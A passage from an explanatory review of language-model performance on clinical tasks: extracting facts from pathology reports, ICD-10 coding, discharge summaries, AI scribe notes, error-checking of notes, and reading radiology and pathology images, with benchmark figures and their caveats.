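| Report revision (melanoma) | 0.30 | 0.59 |

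Models extract well-defined measurements and locations about as consistently as people do. They are less consistent than people on some fields that require counting or interpretation, such as cerebellar infarcts.

A model can score above human agreement without being more accurate than the annotators, because the researchers compared models with the final agreed answer but compared annotators with one another. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time would agree on only about 81% of cases if they made different mistakes. The model scores also come from the best of 90 combinations of model and prompt, so they are somewhat inflated.

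Spaanderman and colleagues conclude that the task matters more than the size of the model or the prompt. Large, medium and small models had average scores of 0.78, 0.77 and 0.77, whereas the best score for each set of reports ranged from 0.70 for Dutch soft-tissue tumours to 0.95 for liver tumours. Part of that range arose because numbers, categories and free text were scored with different measures. The conclusion doesn't hold for models of about four billion parameters or fewer, which averaged only 0.57. Prompting also mattered in some cases, and where the prompt graph worked best, it raised scores by an average of 12.7% over a bare instruction.

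Language made little difference by comparison. The best score on soft-tissue tumours was 0.76 in English and 0.70 in Dutch. Human agreement also fell, from 0.73 to 0.68, so the Dutch reports or their annotation rules may have been harder.

### Lung cancer staging in ClinBench

Cancer staging tests whether a model can both extract facts and apply rules. *ClinBench* (Villanueva-Miranda, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2023 and 2024 on four extraction tasks, one of which required T, N, overall stage and histology from 774 lung cancer pathology reports. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ClinBench* page gives case-by-case results for three of the models. GPT-4o got 87.5% of the fields right, GPT-4o mini 80.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 77.9%.

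The correct answers for the hardest of the twelve published sample cases are TX, NX, stage IV and adenocarcinoma. TX and NX mean that nobody could assess the tumour or the nodes, and stage IV means distant metastases. The three models got a quarter of these fields right between them. A model that treats every report as if it contains a tumour size and a node count will do badly on such a case.

Some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the answer key. Four of the sample cases have a T2a tumour and no involved nodes, but the key lists three as stage IB and the fourth as "stage I". Exact matching would mark a model wrong on the fourth for correctly answering IB. Another case combines T2a with N1, and the key lists it as stage IIA, which follows the seventh edition of the staging rules. A model using the eighth edition would be marked wrong unless the prompt supplied the older rules.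 Twelve cases are too few to show how often such problems occur.

### Why billing codes are harder

Diagnosis coding also turns text into fixed values, but there are tens of thousands to choose from. In the US version of ICD-10, our patient's cancer has the code C34.11. The same cancer in the left upper lobe is C34.12, and C34.10 leaves the side unspecified. The involved lymph node, her past smoking and her long-term use of a blood thinner each have their own code. The order of the codes also matters. If she is later admitted to hospital only for chemotherapy, the chemotherapy code goes first and the cancer code second.

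In February 2026, the benchmarking company Vals AI reported a 32-point gap between writing notes and coding. According to *Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works* (Krishnan, 2026), the best score was 88.09% on the company's note-writing benchmark, MedScribe, by GPT 5.1, and 55.92% on its coding benchmark, MedCode, by Gemini 3 Flash. Because the gap compares two different models, the gap for a single model can be much smaller or larger, as the later leaderboards show. The scores below come from Vals AI's *MedScribe* (2026), updated on 29 October, and *MedCode* (2026), updated on 19 November.

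| Model | Note writing | Coding | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.92% | 55.92% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.98% | 63.57% | 27.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.43% | 58.80% | 28.6 |
| GPT 5.1 | 88.09% | 52.73% | 35.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.91% | 48.49% | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.43% | 49.80% | 41.6 |

Claude Opus 5 leads on coding, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads on note writing. Coding is still a weakness, and newer models are not reliably better at it. Opus 5.5 scores almost 14 points below Opus 5 on coding.

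The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two benchmarks score answers differently. In MedScribe, a judge model uses a rubric to grade notes based on synthetic doctor-patient conversations, and longer notes tend to score higher. In MedCode, the model receives the notes from a whole hospital stay and must produce the codes that two professional coders agreed on. The coders could use a lookup tool, but the models received only the records.

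Krishnan attributes the low coding scores to the rules for which code takes precedence, how to handle several conditions at once, and which of several similar codes applies. MedCode's error analysis gives this explanation limited support. Models rarely confused primary and secondary diagnoses. Most errors were codes the model left out completely, and the best models still did poorly when Vals AI required only the right category, such as depression, and ignored the exact type. Confusion between near-identical codes can't explain those errors.

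The models may have missed these conditions, or detected them but left them out as too minor to code. They did worst on codes for mental health and for factors that influence a person's health, such as past smoking and long-term drug use. A summary of our patient's stay could reasonably omit both of those factors, but a coder would include them.

Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), however, found that a substantial share of model failures were near misses, in which the model chose a code close to the correct one in the code hierarchy. They also released a benchmark of outpatient notes, partly because hospital datasets often lack complete evidence for their codes. A single clinic visit usually has fewer diagnoses to miss than a hospital stay, which could explain why the two analyses emphasise different errors.

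Models also seem to do worse when they have more codes to choose from. HCC Buddy's *An ICD coding model scored 0.709 on a 50-code subset* reports that the same model scored 0.527 across all 15,761 codes. The conditions in the smaller set were probably more common, which may explain part of the drop.

In an older experiment, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested models' memory for codes without using patient notes. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 the official descriptions of more than 27,000 codes and asked for the matching codes. Each model got fewer than half right. These models are long out of date, but the test shows that a model can understand a diagnosis and still not know its code.

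### Testing the explanations

The best way to test whether long records make models lose facts is to shorten the records without removing facts. In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) built a program that deletes template text and repeated passages but keeps the first copy of anything a clinician pasted more than once. It removed 47.3% of the text in the records of 1,000 random patients. The team then had models extract 13 conditions from the records of liver transplant patients and seven facts about childbirth from obstetric records, using both the full and the shortened versions. Average F1 changed by between −0.009 and +0.004. Repetition therefore did little harm, but the result is weaker evidence about records that are long because the patient has had many illnesses.

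Other studies compare long records with short ones, so the patients differ too. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), accuracy fell only slightly on longer records for two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but steeply for a 7-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between note length and GPT-5's accuracy. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) found lower accuracy and poorer use of the relevant evidence with longer histories, but it tests clinical decisions, not extraction alone.

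The position of a fact may matter more than the length of the record. In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), six model variants were least accurate on facts 70–80% of the way through a record. Accuracy there was 37.6%, 21.9 points below the best position, and laboratory values and drugs were affected most. But that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 52.5%), and the average loss of accuracy across the middle of the record was only 2.0 points.

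**Scattered evidence.** It is plausible that models lose facts when the evidence is spread across a note, but this explanation has less direct support. Spaanderman and colleagues found lower scores on fields that draw on information from several places, but those fields were often also ambiguous. *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (2026), by Huang, Nezafati and colleagues, gives an example from a colon cancer report that never named the part of the colon containing the tumour. The specimen's length and the tumour's distance from each end placed it in the ascending colon, but Llama 3.3 70B got the site wrong. Huang and colleagues suspect that a sentence about a perforation in the neighbouring caecum misled the model.

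There is strong evidence that models miss facts a note implies but doesn't state. In MedicalBench, models must decide whether a hospital note supports a possible diagnosis, across 823 pairs of notes and diagnoses. In one case, the patient takes three drugs that together point to kidney failure, but GPT-5 rejected that diagnosis because the note never mentioned it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had the best F1, 0.62. This score doesn't reflect typical performance, because Yang and colleagues built the positive cases from diagnoses that two earlier OpenAI models had both missed.

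They then added an instruction to consider implied evidence, and GPT-5 found 175 of the 352 supported diagnoses, compared with 85 without the instruction. So the model could identify some of the missing facts but had treated the task as limited to explicit statements. When the team added sentences that interpreted the evidence, such as one linking low haemoglobin to anaemia, the number rose to 241. That gain is less informative because such a sentence nearly states the diagnosis.

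A rigid output format can make a correct value count as wrong, but it may help overall. When Villanueva-Miranda and colleagues removed ClinBench's structured template, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.46 for GPT-4o and from 0.90 to 0.24 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The template also defined the task, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Some of the drop may come from correct answers that the scoring program couldn't match.

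**Unclear annotation rules.** In *SIFTING* (Hess, van Veenendaal and colleagues, 2026), four specialists independently assigned a T stage to each of the same 130 lung cancer radiology reports. Pairs of specialists agreed on an average of 81.6% of reports. All four agreed on 77 reports at first and on 118 after discussion.

The team's own system, built on Llama 3.3 70B, got 72 of 76 reports right where the specialists had agreed from the start, and 31 of 39 where they had reached agreement only through discussion. The reports the specialists had first disagreed on were a third of the total but accounted for two thirds of the system's errors. Unclear rules are one possible reason, but some reports may just be difficult for everyone.

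Clearer rules seem to help. Spaanderman and colleagues revised both the prompts and the reference answers for liver tumours after early results exposed ambiguities, and the final score on that task was 0.95, the highest of any task. The revision may also have moved the reference answers closer to what the models were already producing.

Whether a model should infer a diagnosis can depend on the purpose. A researcher looking for patients with anaemia may want a model to infer it from a low haemoglobin result. But US coding guidelines don't allow a coder to do this unless a clinician has noted that the result matters.

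### Validation rules, source quotations and second passes

Software can prevent invalid formats altogether. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. SIFTING sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero, then rescales the others:

new probability = old probability ÷ sum of the old probabilities of all permitted tokens

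Suppose a model is filling in our patient's tumour size, and the field accepts only whole millimetres. The model gives a probability of 0.5 to "about", 0.3 to "32", 0.1 to "8" and 0.1 to other words. The software rules out everything except the numbers, so 32 rises to 0.75 and 8 to 0.25. The answer will now be a valid number, but it could still be the size of the benign nodule.

SIFTING uses the same technique to make the model quote the exact phrase that supports a value. The model can't invent a quotation, and a doctor can check the value against it in seconds. The system goes through a report sentence by sentence, classifies each finding as positive, possible or negative, and applies the staging rules only to the positive findings. It agreed with the specialists' final T stage in 90% of reports (95% confidence interval 84–95%). The largest reasoning models did about as well from a single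 prompt, but SIFTING used a compressed Llama model that ran on one graphics processor. The 90% is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the quotations add to accuracy.

Validation rules can also catch contradictions between fields. A record that lists cancer at the edge of the removed tissue, but also lists a distance of 0.3 cm between the cancer and the nearest edge, must contain an error. Huang and colleagues had models check their own answers for such conflicts, compare them with the report and relevant guidelines, and revise until the answers stopped changing.

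| Task | Model | First answer | After repeated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer, eight fields (F1) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Ewing sarcoma, staining pattern (accuracy) | GPT-5.1 | 0.870 | 0.927 |
| Lung cancer, T (accuracy) | Llama 3.3 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Lung cancer, N (accuracy) | Llama 3.3 | 0.885 | 0.948 |
| Lung cancer, overall stage (accuracy) | Llama 3.3 | 0.680 | 0.833 |

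Accuracy improved most for overall stage, and the reason seems to be that the second passes removed most of the mismatches between the stage and its parts. If errors in T and N were independent and the model always applied the staging rules correctly, its first answers would have given the right stage in about 75% of cases (0.842 × 0.885), but the actual figure was 68%. After the checks, the same rough calculation gives 84%, and the actual figure was 83%. The remaining errors seem to be mainly in T and N themselves.

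Repeated checks didn't correct the error in the colon case, because the model applied the same faulty reasoning about anatomy each time. In 24 of the 217 colorectal reports, the model kept switching between two values for one or two fields. A hospital could have a person review such reports, since the switching is a sign of uncertainty.

Extra steps also take time. In the study by Spaanderman and colleagues, a prompt with three worked examples took 4.5 seconds per report, while the prompt graph took 37.6 seconds. The difference is trivial for one patient but adds up over a hospital's archive.

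Letting models look up billing codes can reduce errors. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes a test on 500 emergency visits, in which models first described the diagnosis in plain words and then chose a code from a list of real examples. Their accuracy rose to match or exceed that of humans. Yuan and colleagues found that verifying each proposed code in a separate step helped with near misses. Neither method would recover a diagnosis that the model never proposed, which is the more common failure in MedCode.

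## What goes wrong when models write, summarise or check clinical notes?

Models tend to score higher for writing notes than for extracting facts or codes. Part of the reason is that an extraction form has a field for every expected fact, so a missing fact leaves a visible gap. A note has no such fields. Suppose a model summarises the visit at which our 63-year-old patient's specialist plans her biopsy:

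> Three months of cough, 7 kg weight loss. Ex-smoker. CT shows a 3 cm mass in the right lung. Biopsy next week, results in clinic.

Every statement is true and the note reads well, but it omits her blood thinner, which could make her bleed during the biopsy. An extraction test would count an empty "current drugs" field as an error, but a reader of this note would notice the omission only by checking the record or already knowing about the drug. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a doctor can delete a false statement on sight but has to reconstruct the visit from memory to find an omission.

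Summaries also have to leave out most of the source material, and graders usually reward brevity, so a model that loses marks for an omission can regain them because its summary is shorter.

### Discharge summaries

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the notes from each stay, and 22 physicians compared the result with the summary by the patient's own physician, without knowing which was which. Each pair had two reviewers, who checked both summaries against the full notes for errors.

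| | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Invented statements per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Errors with potential for permanent harm, in all 100 summaries | 6 | 5 |

Omissions account for most of the difference. The physicians' slightly higher rate of invented statements could be due to chance, or to physicians adding things they knew but had not recorded in the notes. Despite the extra errors, the model's summaries scored about the same as the physicians' for overall quality (3.67 against 3.77 out of 5). Reviewers found them less comprehensive but more concise and coherent.

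Few of the errors were dangerous. Omissions made up five of the model's six most serious errors and all five of the physicians'. The model's errors were on average as harmful as the physicians', but reviewers judged its summaries more harmful overall (0.84 against 0.36 on a 0–7 scale), probably because they contained more errors. Both averages are below 1, the level for mild distress or inconvenience.

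*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off with GPT-4o at a Dutch hospital. Two clinicians from a group of eight rated each of 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written which. The model's summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204. The model had a lower median score for completeness (4.5 against 5.0) but a higher one for conciseness (5.0 against 4.5), and both had a total score of 14 out of 15.

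The physicians' and the model's summaries differed more in whether clinicians trusted them. Both reviewers said they would trust the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. They both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, and half of these left out the clinical course, the account of what happened to the patient in hospital.

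The reviewers reported no invented content, but they didn't have the patients' full records. They could catch statements that were implausible or conflicted with the other version, but they could have missed a plausible invention. The study also didn't count individual errors or rate their potential for harm.

Stanford has tested a system built on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in daily work. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 hospital physicians received its draft discharge summaries, which had low potential for harm. However, the physicians gave feedback on only 100 of 1,274 drafts, and they had chosen to use 88 of those, so the results may leave out the worst drafts.

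### Visit notes drafted from recordings

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note. In a study by a company that sells one, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from model-written notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions affecting 3.45% of the transcript sentences. A transcript usually has more sentences than its note, so the ratio of omissions to inventions was probably higher than the ratio of these two percentages.

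In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. Fox works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems. A language model searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each suspected error, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived this check in 177 notes (31.3%).

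Some of the errors involved drugs. One note recorded half a patient's actual dose of paracetamol, and another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls.

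The scribes had no access to patient records, which in normal use might supply a name, sex or date. When invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The team graded 476 of 617 errors as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety. The process had already removed most minor errors, so this proportion doesn't apply to all scribe errors. It also counted some errors more than once. By the team's main estimate, the 618 findings correspond to about 265 distinct errors.

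The error rate depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error. When the team reviewed a fifth of the notes again under different standards, the share with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%. Clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 findings, but they also judged that all 13 of the possible errors they saw that had been rejected were real. Either the strict standard missed many errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

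Omissions were only 23.1% of the errors in this audit, compared with 54–86% in three earlier audits that relied on human reviewers. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven scribes on eight recorded consultations and also found that omissions were the main error. The share of notes with omissions varies less between studies. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians found omissions in 18% of the 356 notes they reviewed, out of 7,545 that a scribe had drafted for them.

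Comparisons of AI-written notes with clinicians' own give conflicting results. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study that compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, based on recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know the source of each note, scored the human notes higher for every visit. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). But *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments and found that the scribe scored higher, with 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians.

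The human notes may explain the difference. In the simulated visits, the clinicians only had to write a good note from a recording, while in the real appointments they also had to treat the patient. The recordings were also difficult. NEJM Clinician mentions accented speech in two visits, background noise in one and masks in another.

The real-appointment study also shows that a quality score can depend heavily on how a note is organised. The scribe's largest advantage over the clinicians was in organisation (4.67 against 3.89 out of 5), while the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate (4.83 against 4.67).

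### Telling a correct note from a flawed one

A hospital might have a second model check each note for these errors. Benchmarks for this task usually contain correct notes and copies with one error inserted. For our patient, the correct note might say "stop the blood thinner before the biopsy", and the flawed copy might say "continue the blood thinner at full dose through the biopsy".

In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one containing an error, in English, Chinese and Japanese. The models checked one note at a time for errors, and a pair counted as right only if the model flagged the flawed note and cleared the correct one. Flipping a coin for each note would get 25% of pairs right. Thirteen of the 15 models scored below that, although their F1 scores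 often looked moderate. The best model, Qwen 3-32B, got 28.0% of pairs right.

To see how F1 can mislead, suppose three checkers each review ten pairs, or 20 notes.

| Checker | Flawed notes flagged | Correct notes flagged | F1 | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every note | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Flags most notes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.64 | 0 or 1 |
| Flags selectively | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 4 to 6 |

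The first checker flags every note, so it finds every error, and half its flags are right because half the notes are flawed. Its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67, the same F1 as the selective checker. But it can't distinguish the flawed note from the correct one in any pair.

The real models show the same pattern. On the main English test set, Gemma 3-4B had an F1 above 0.65 but got 5.5% of pairs right. GPT-5 mini, a proprietary model that Zhang and Beheshti ran for comparison, had an F1 of 0.66 and got 42.3% right. On three of the four test sets, the three models with the highest F1 all ranked outside the top three on the paired test. A hospital that chose a checker by F1 could easily pick one of the worst at the paired test.

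"Below chance" makes some of the models sound worse than they are, because a coin flip would get both notes in a pair wrong 25% of the time, as often as it would get both right. The percentage of pairs where a model gets both notes right, minus the percentage where it gets both wrong, equals the percentage of flawed notes it flags minus the percentage of correct notes it flags. MedGemma 27B flagged 61.2% of flawed notes and 44.0% of correct ones, a difference of 17.2 points. It got both notes right in 23.1% of pairs, so it must have got both wrong in only about 6%. It could tell some notes apart, but it gave both notes the same answer in most pairs. Gemma 3-4B got both notes right in 4.6% of pairs and, by the same calculation, both wrong in about 3%, so it had almost no ability to tell them apart.

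When the models flagged both notes in an English pair, they quoted the altered sentence from the flawed note 69% of the time, compared with the 12.6% expected from picking a sentence at random. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can find the relevant sentence but can't judge it. The models may instead have quoted it because it contains the diagnosis or treatment, which stands out in any note.

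Telling the models to be cautious mostly changed how many notes they flagged. With either prompt, at least 13 of the 15 models got fewer than 25% of pairs right.

These results are for open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the newest models of late 2026 may do much better. GPT-5 mini's score is some evidence of this, though the test notes may have been in its training data. It still failed on more than half the pairs.

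### Checking for missing facts

All the errors in those pairs were wrong statements. Omissions are harder to test, because researchers need a note they know is complete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy between each note and its transcript. In one collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. The standard was strict, since a concise note can reasonably leave some things out, but the findings show that omissions are common in clinicians' notes too.

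The team repaired the notes using the transcripts, then made flawed copies that lacked one fact, had false content added or had a detail changed. A model from the GPT family, prompted in eight ways, compared each note with its transcript. The table shows how often it rated the flawed copy below the complete note, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 50%, because the model only has to rank two notes.

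| Type of error | Flawed copy rated lower |
|---|---|
| Added or altered content | 79–94% |
| Missing fact | 50–63% |

Fox and colleagues argue that a checker can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to compare. In practice, a hospital has only one version of each note, and the checkers did even worse when judging single notes than when comparing pairs. The prompt that was best at ordering pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of complete ones.

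Rewording the prompt, asking eight times and using software to improve the prompt did not make the checkers usable. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Running each stage as a separate step caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Doing everything in one prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed omissions when the note referred to the missing fact elsewhere. For example, if the drug list omits our patient's blood thinner but the plan refers to "her anticoagulant", a checker may count the drug as recorded.

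There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, the team built its benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, which may favour checkers that work the same way. A physician did side with the multi-step checker on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary one, but that physician was one of the authors. Second, the ordinary GPT checkers ran without reasoning before they answered, to keep costs realistic. A Gemini-family model that did reason caught about 20% of omissions with the same kind of prompt, and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of complete notes.

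Models are more useful for checking the statements in a note than for finding omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a model with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. Access to the record also matters for finding omissions, since a checker given only our patient's visit note could not detect that her blood thinner was missing. Models' weakness at finding omissions may also explain why they found relatively few in the audit of three scribes.

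A note that passes such a check may still be incomplete. Suppose 150 of a clinic's 1,000 notes are missing an important fact, roughly the rate in that audit. The one-prompt checker would catch about 55 of them and wrongly flag about 53 complete notes, so only about half its flags would be right. Of the 892 notes it passed, 95 would still have an omission, or about 11%, compared with 15% before the check. The clinic would still need someone to check the notes, although clinicians miss many errors too. The true figures could be better or worse, because the checkers' flagging thresholds did not carry over from the benchmark to notes from commercial scribes.

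## How well do models read radiology and pathology images?

The CT scan of our 63-year-old patient's chest has several hundred cross-sections, called slices, and her radiologist scrolls through all of them. A scanner turns the glass slide from her biopsy into an image of a billion pixels or more. In published tests, multimodal models rarely receive the full scan or slide image. They get a few slices, a video or some cropped fields of view, usually chosen by an expert. This selection discards information but also shows the model where to look, so it can lower or raise a score.

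### What reaches the model

A CT scanner records density on a scale with thousands of steps (4,096 at 12 bits), while an ordinary image or video has 256 shades of grey. Radiologists therefore adjust the window, the range of densities that the screen spreads across its greys. A lung window shows fine detail in the air-filled lung but makes the heart and lymph nodes look almost uniformly white. A video exported in that window would show our patient's mass clearly but could hide an enlarged lymph node beside her windpipe, a finding that would change her stage.

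Sampling can also drop slices from a scan. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes RadM-Bench, a radiology benchmark that presents scans as videos. At 10 frames per second the model gets every frame, a median of 163 per case. At 2 frames per second it gets one in five, or about 33. If our patient's slices are 1 mm apart, her 3 cm mass appears on about 30 of them, and about six would remain at the lower rate. A second nodule of 3 mm would appear on only three slices, and there is a 40% chance that the model would get none of them.

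Pathology slides lose far more detail when they are prepared for a model. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models at most eight fields from each case, each reduced to 1,024 pixels on the longer side. Eight such images hold no more than 8.4 million pixels, less than 1% of a billion-pixel slide. A low-power field shows how the tissue is arranged but blurs the nuclei, while a high-power field shows the nuclei in only a tiny area. Unlike a pathologist, the model can't go back to the slide or order another stain when it is unsure.

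In RadM-Bench and CaseScope, experts select what to show the model. The radiologist who prepared each RadM-Bench video chose the window that best showed the disease, and four pathologists agreed on the most representative fields for CaseScope's teaching cases. On an ordinary slide, the only cancer cells may be in one corner. A good score on selected images therefore means that a model can interpret a finding once someone else has found it.

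### Whole scans and chosen slices

RadM-Bench measures how much choosing the slices helps models by testing them on the same patients with chosen slices and with whole scans. Half of its 720 cases are English teaching cases from Eurorad, the library that Kim and colleagues used for their test on written findings, and half are routine cases from a hospital in Henan, China. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 each gave five ranked diagnoses per case.

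Two radiologists graded every diagnosis from 0 to 3. A diagnosis got 1 point for the right class of disease, 2 if it also gave either the location or the cause, and 3 if it gave both. Each grade was multiplied by a weight that fell from 1.0 for the first diagnosis to 0.2 for the fifth, and the highest result was the score. If a model listed tuberculosis first for our patient and a complete description of her cancer second, it would score 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

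The table gives the mean scores of the four proprietary models on the hospital cases. Every column includes the patient's history.

| Model | History only | Chosen slices | Video, one frame in five | Video, every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

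Chosen slices raised the scores of all ten models by 23% to 57% on these cases. The eight models that could process every frame of a scan all scored lower with whole scans than with the chosen slices, by 5% to 31%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking did no better with the whole scan than with no images.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models can't pick out the slices that matter. That is plausible, and missing slices can't explain the result, because six of the eight models did no better with every slice than with one in five. But the radiologist found the disease before choosing the slices, a median of two per case. A model given only those slices had part of the answer, so the comparison also shows how much a radiologist's selection helps.

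Converting the scans to video may have contributed too, because it compressed the images, reduced their shades of grey, and prevented the models from scrolling back, changing the window or viewing the body from another angle. Wu and colleagues warn that their result therefore applies to reading a fixed sequence of frames, and that the gap may narrow for models that accept the original scan files. The loss of grey levels probably explains little of the gap, since the chosen slices were also exported as ordinary images in a fixed window, but compression could explain more.

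The averages also hide how much scores changed for individual patients. When GPT-4o received every frame instead of the chosen slices, its mean score fell by only 0.08, but its score rose in 30.6% of cases and fell in 35.8%.

Results on teaching cases did not predict results on hospital cases well. With chosen slices, o3 scored 1.14 on Eurorad and 0.79 on the hospital cases, while InternVL3-78B, an open Chinese model, scored 0.48 and 0.75. On Eurorad, o3's score was more than twice InternVL3-78B's, but on the hospital cases the two were almost equal. Eurorad has been online for years, so some models may have seen its cases in training. The two sets of cases also differ in language, in the number of images and in how many of the diseases are rare. The Chinese text doesn't seem to have lowered the models' scores, because all ten scored lower when the team translated the hospital histories into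 English, though the translation may have lost details.

All ten models averaged less than 1.5 out of 3, which Wu and colleagues describe as below a clinically actionable level. But full marks require both the location and the cause, and no radiologists took the test, so we can't tell how far the models were from a radiologist's score. The scale also means we can't directly compare GPT-4o's 0.81 on the Eurorad images with its result on written Eurorad findings, which Kim and colleagues scored more leniently.

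### How quickly the gap to radiologists has narrowed

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) includes radiologists among its readers. The first version has 50 difficult cases, each with one image from a CT scan, an MRI scan or an X-ray. Readers got no patient history and had to name a single specific diagnosis, with half marks for a partly correct answer. The team has kept the images private so that they don't end up in training data.

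| Reader | Date of test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | 51% in the web interface, 57% on average over three runs through the API |
| Four radiology trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |

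The gap between the best model and the radiologists fell from 53 points to 26 in about three months. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), an update by the same team, reports the Gemini 3.0 Pro result. Among the cases the new model solved was an acute appendicitis in which GPT-5 had failed to locate the appendix and wavered between Crohn's disease and intussusception, where one piece of bowel slides into another. Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described it as swollen and ruled out five similar conditions.

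The claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro overtook the trainees is less certain. Datta and colleagues also report that the trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, these scores average 56%, and no weighting could produce 45%. If 56% is right, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored below the trainees in the web interface and about level with them through the API.

The jump also weakens Datta and colleagues' earlier conclusion that the models' errors of perception were a sign of basic limits, which larger models and more reasoning might not overcome. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which scored 25% with little reasoning and 26% with a lot, although the longer reasoning took 66 seconds per case instead of 10. But a new general-purpose model then nearly doubled GPT-5's score, so the limit on GPT-5 didn't apply to the next generation.

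RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and also scores confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists earned 988.7 of 2,000 possible points and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, earned 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy.

The two results differ because the scoring penalizes confident wrong answers. The maximum is 2,000 points for 200 cases, so a correct answer given with full confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 120 right and 80 wrong would score 400 points. One that got 100 right with full confidence and answered "I don't know" to the rest would score 1,000. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had declined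 to answer more often.

In the clinic, the second model would be easier to work with, because a radiologist could concentrate on the cases it left undiagnosed. By late 2026, the best models had nearly caught up with radiologists at naming difficult diagnoses, but they were worse at identifying when they might be wrong.

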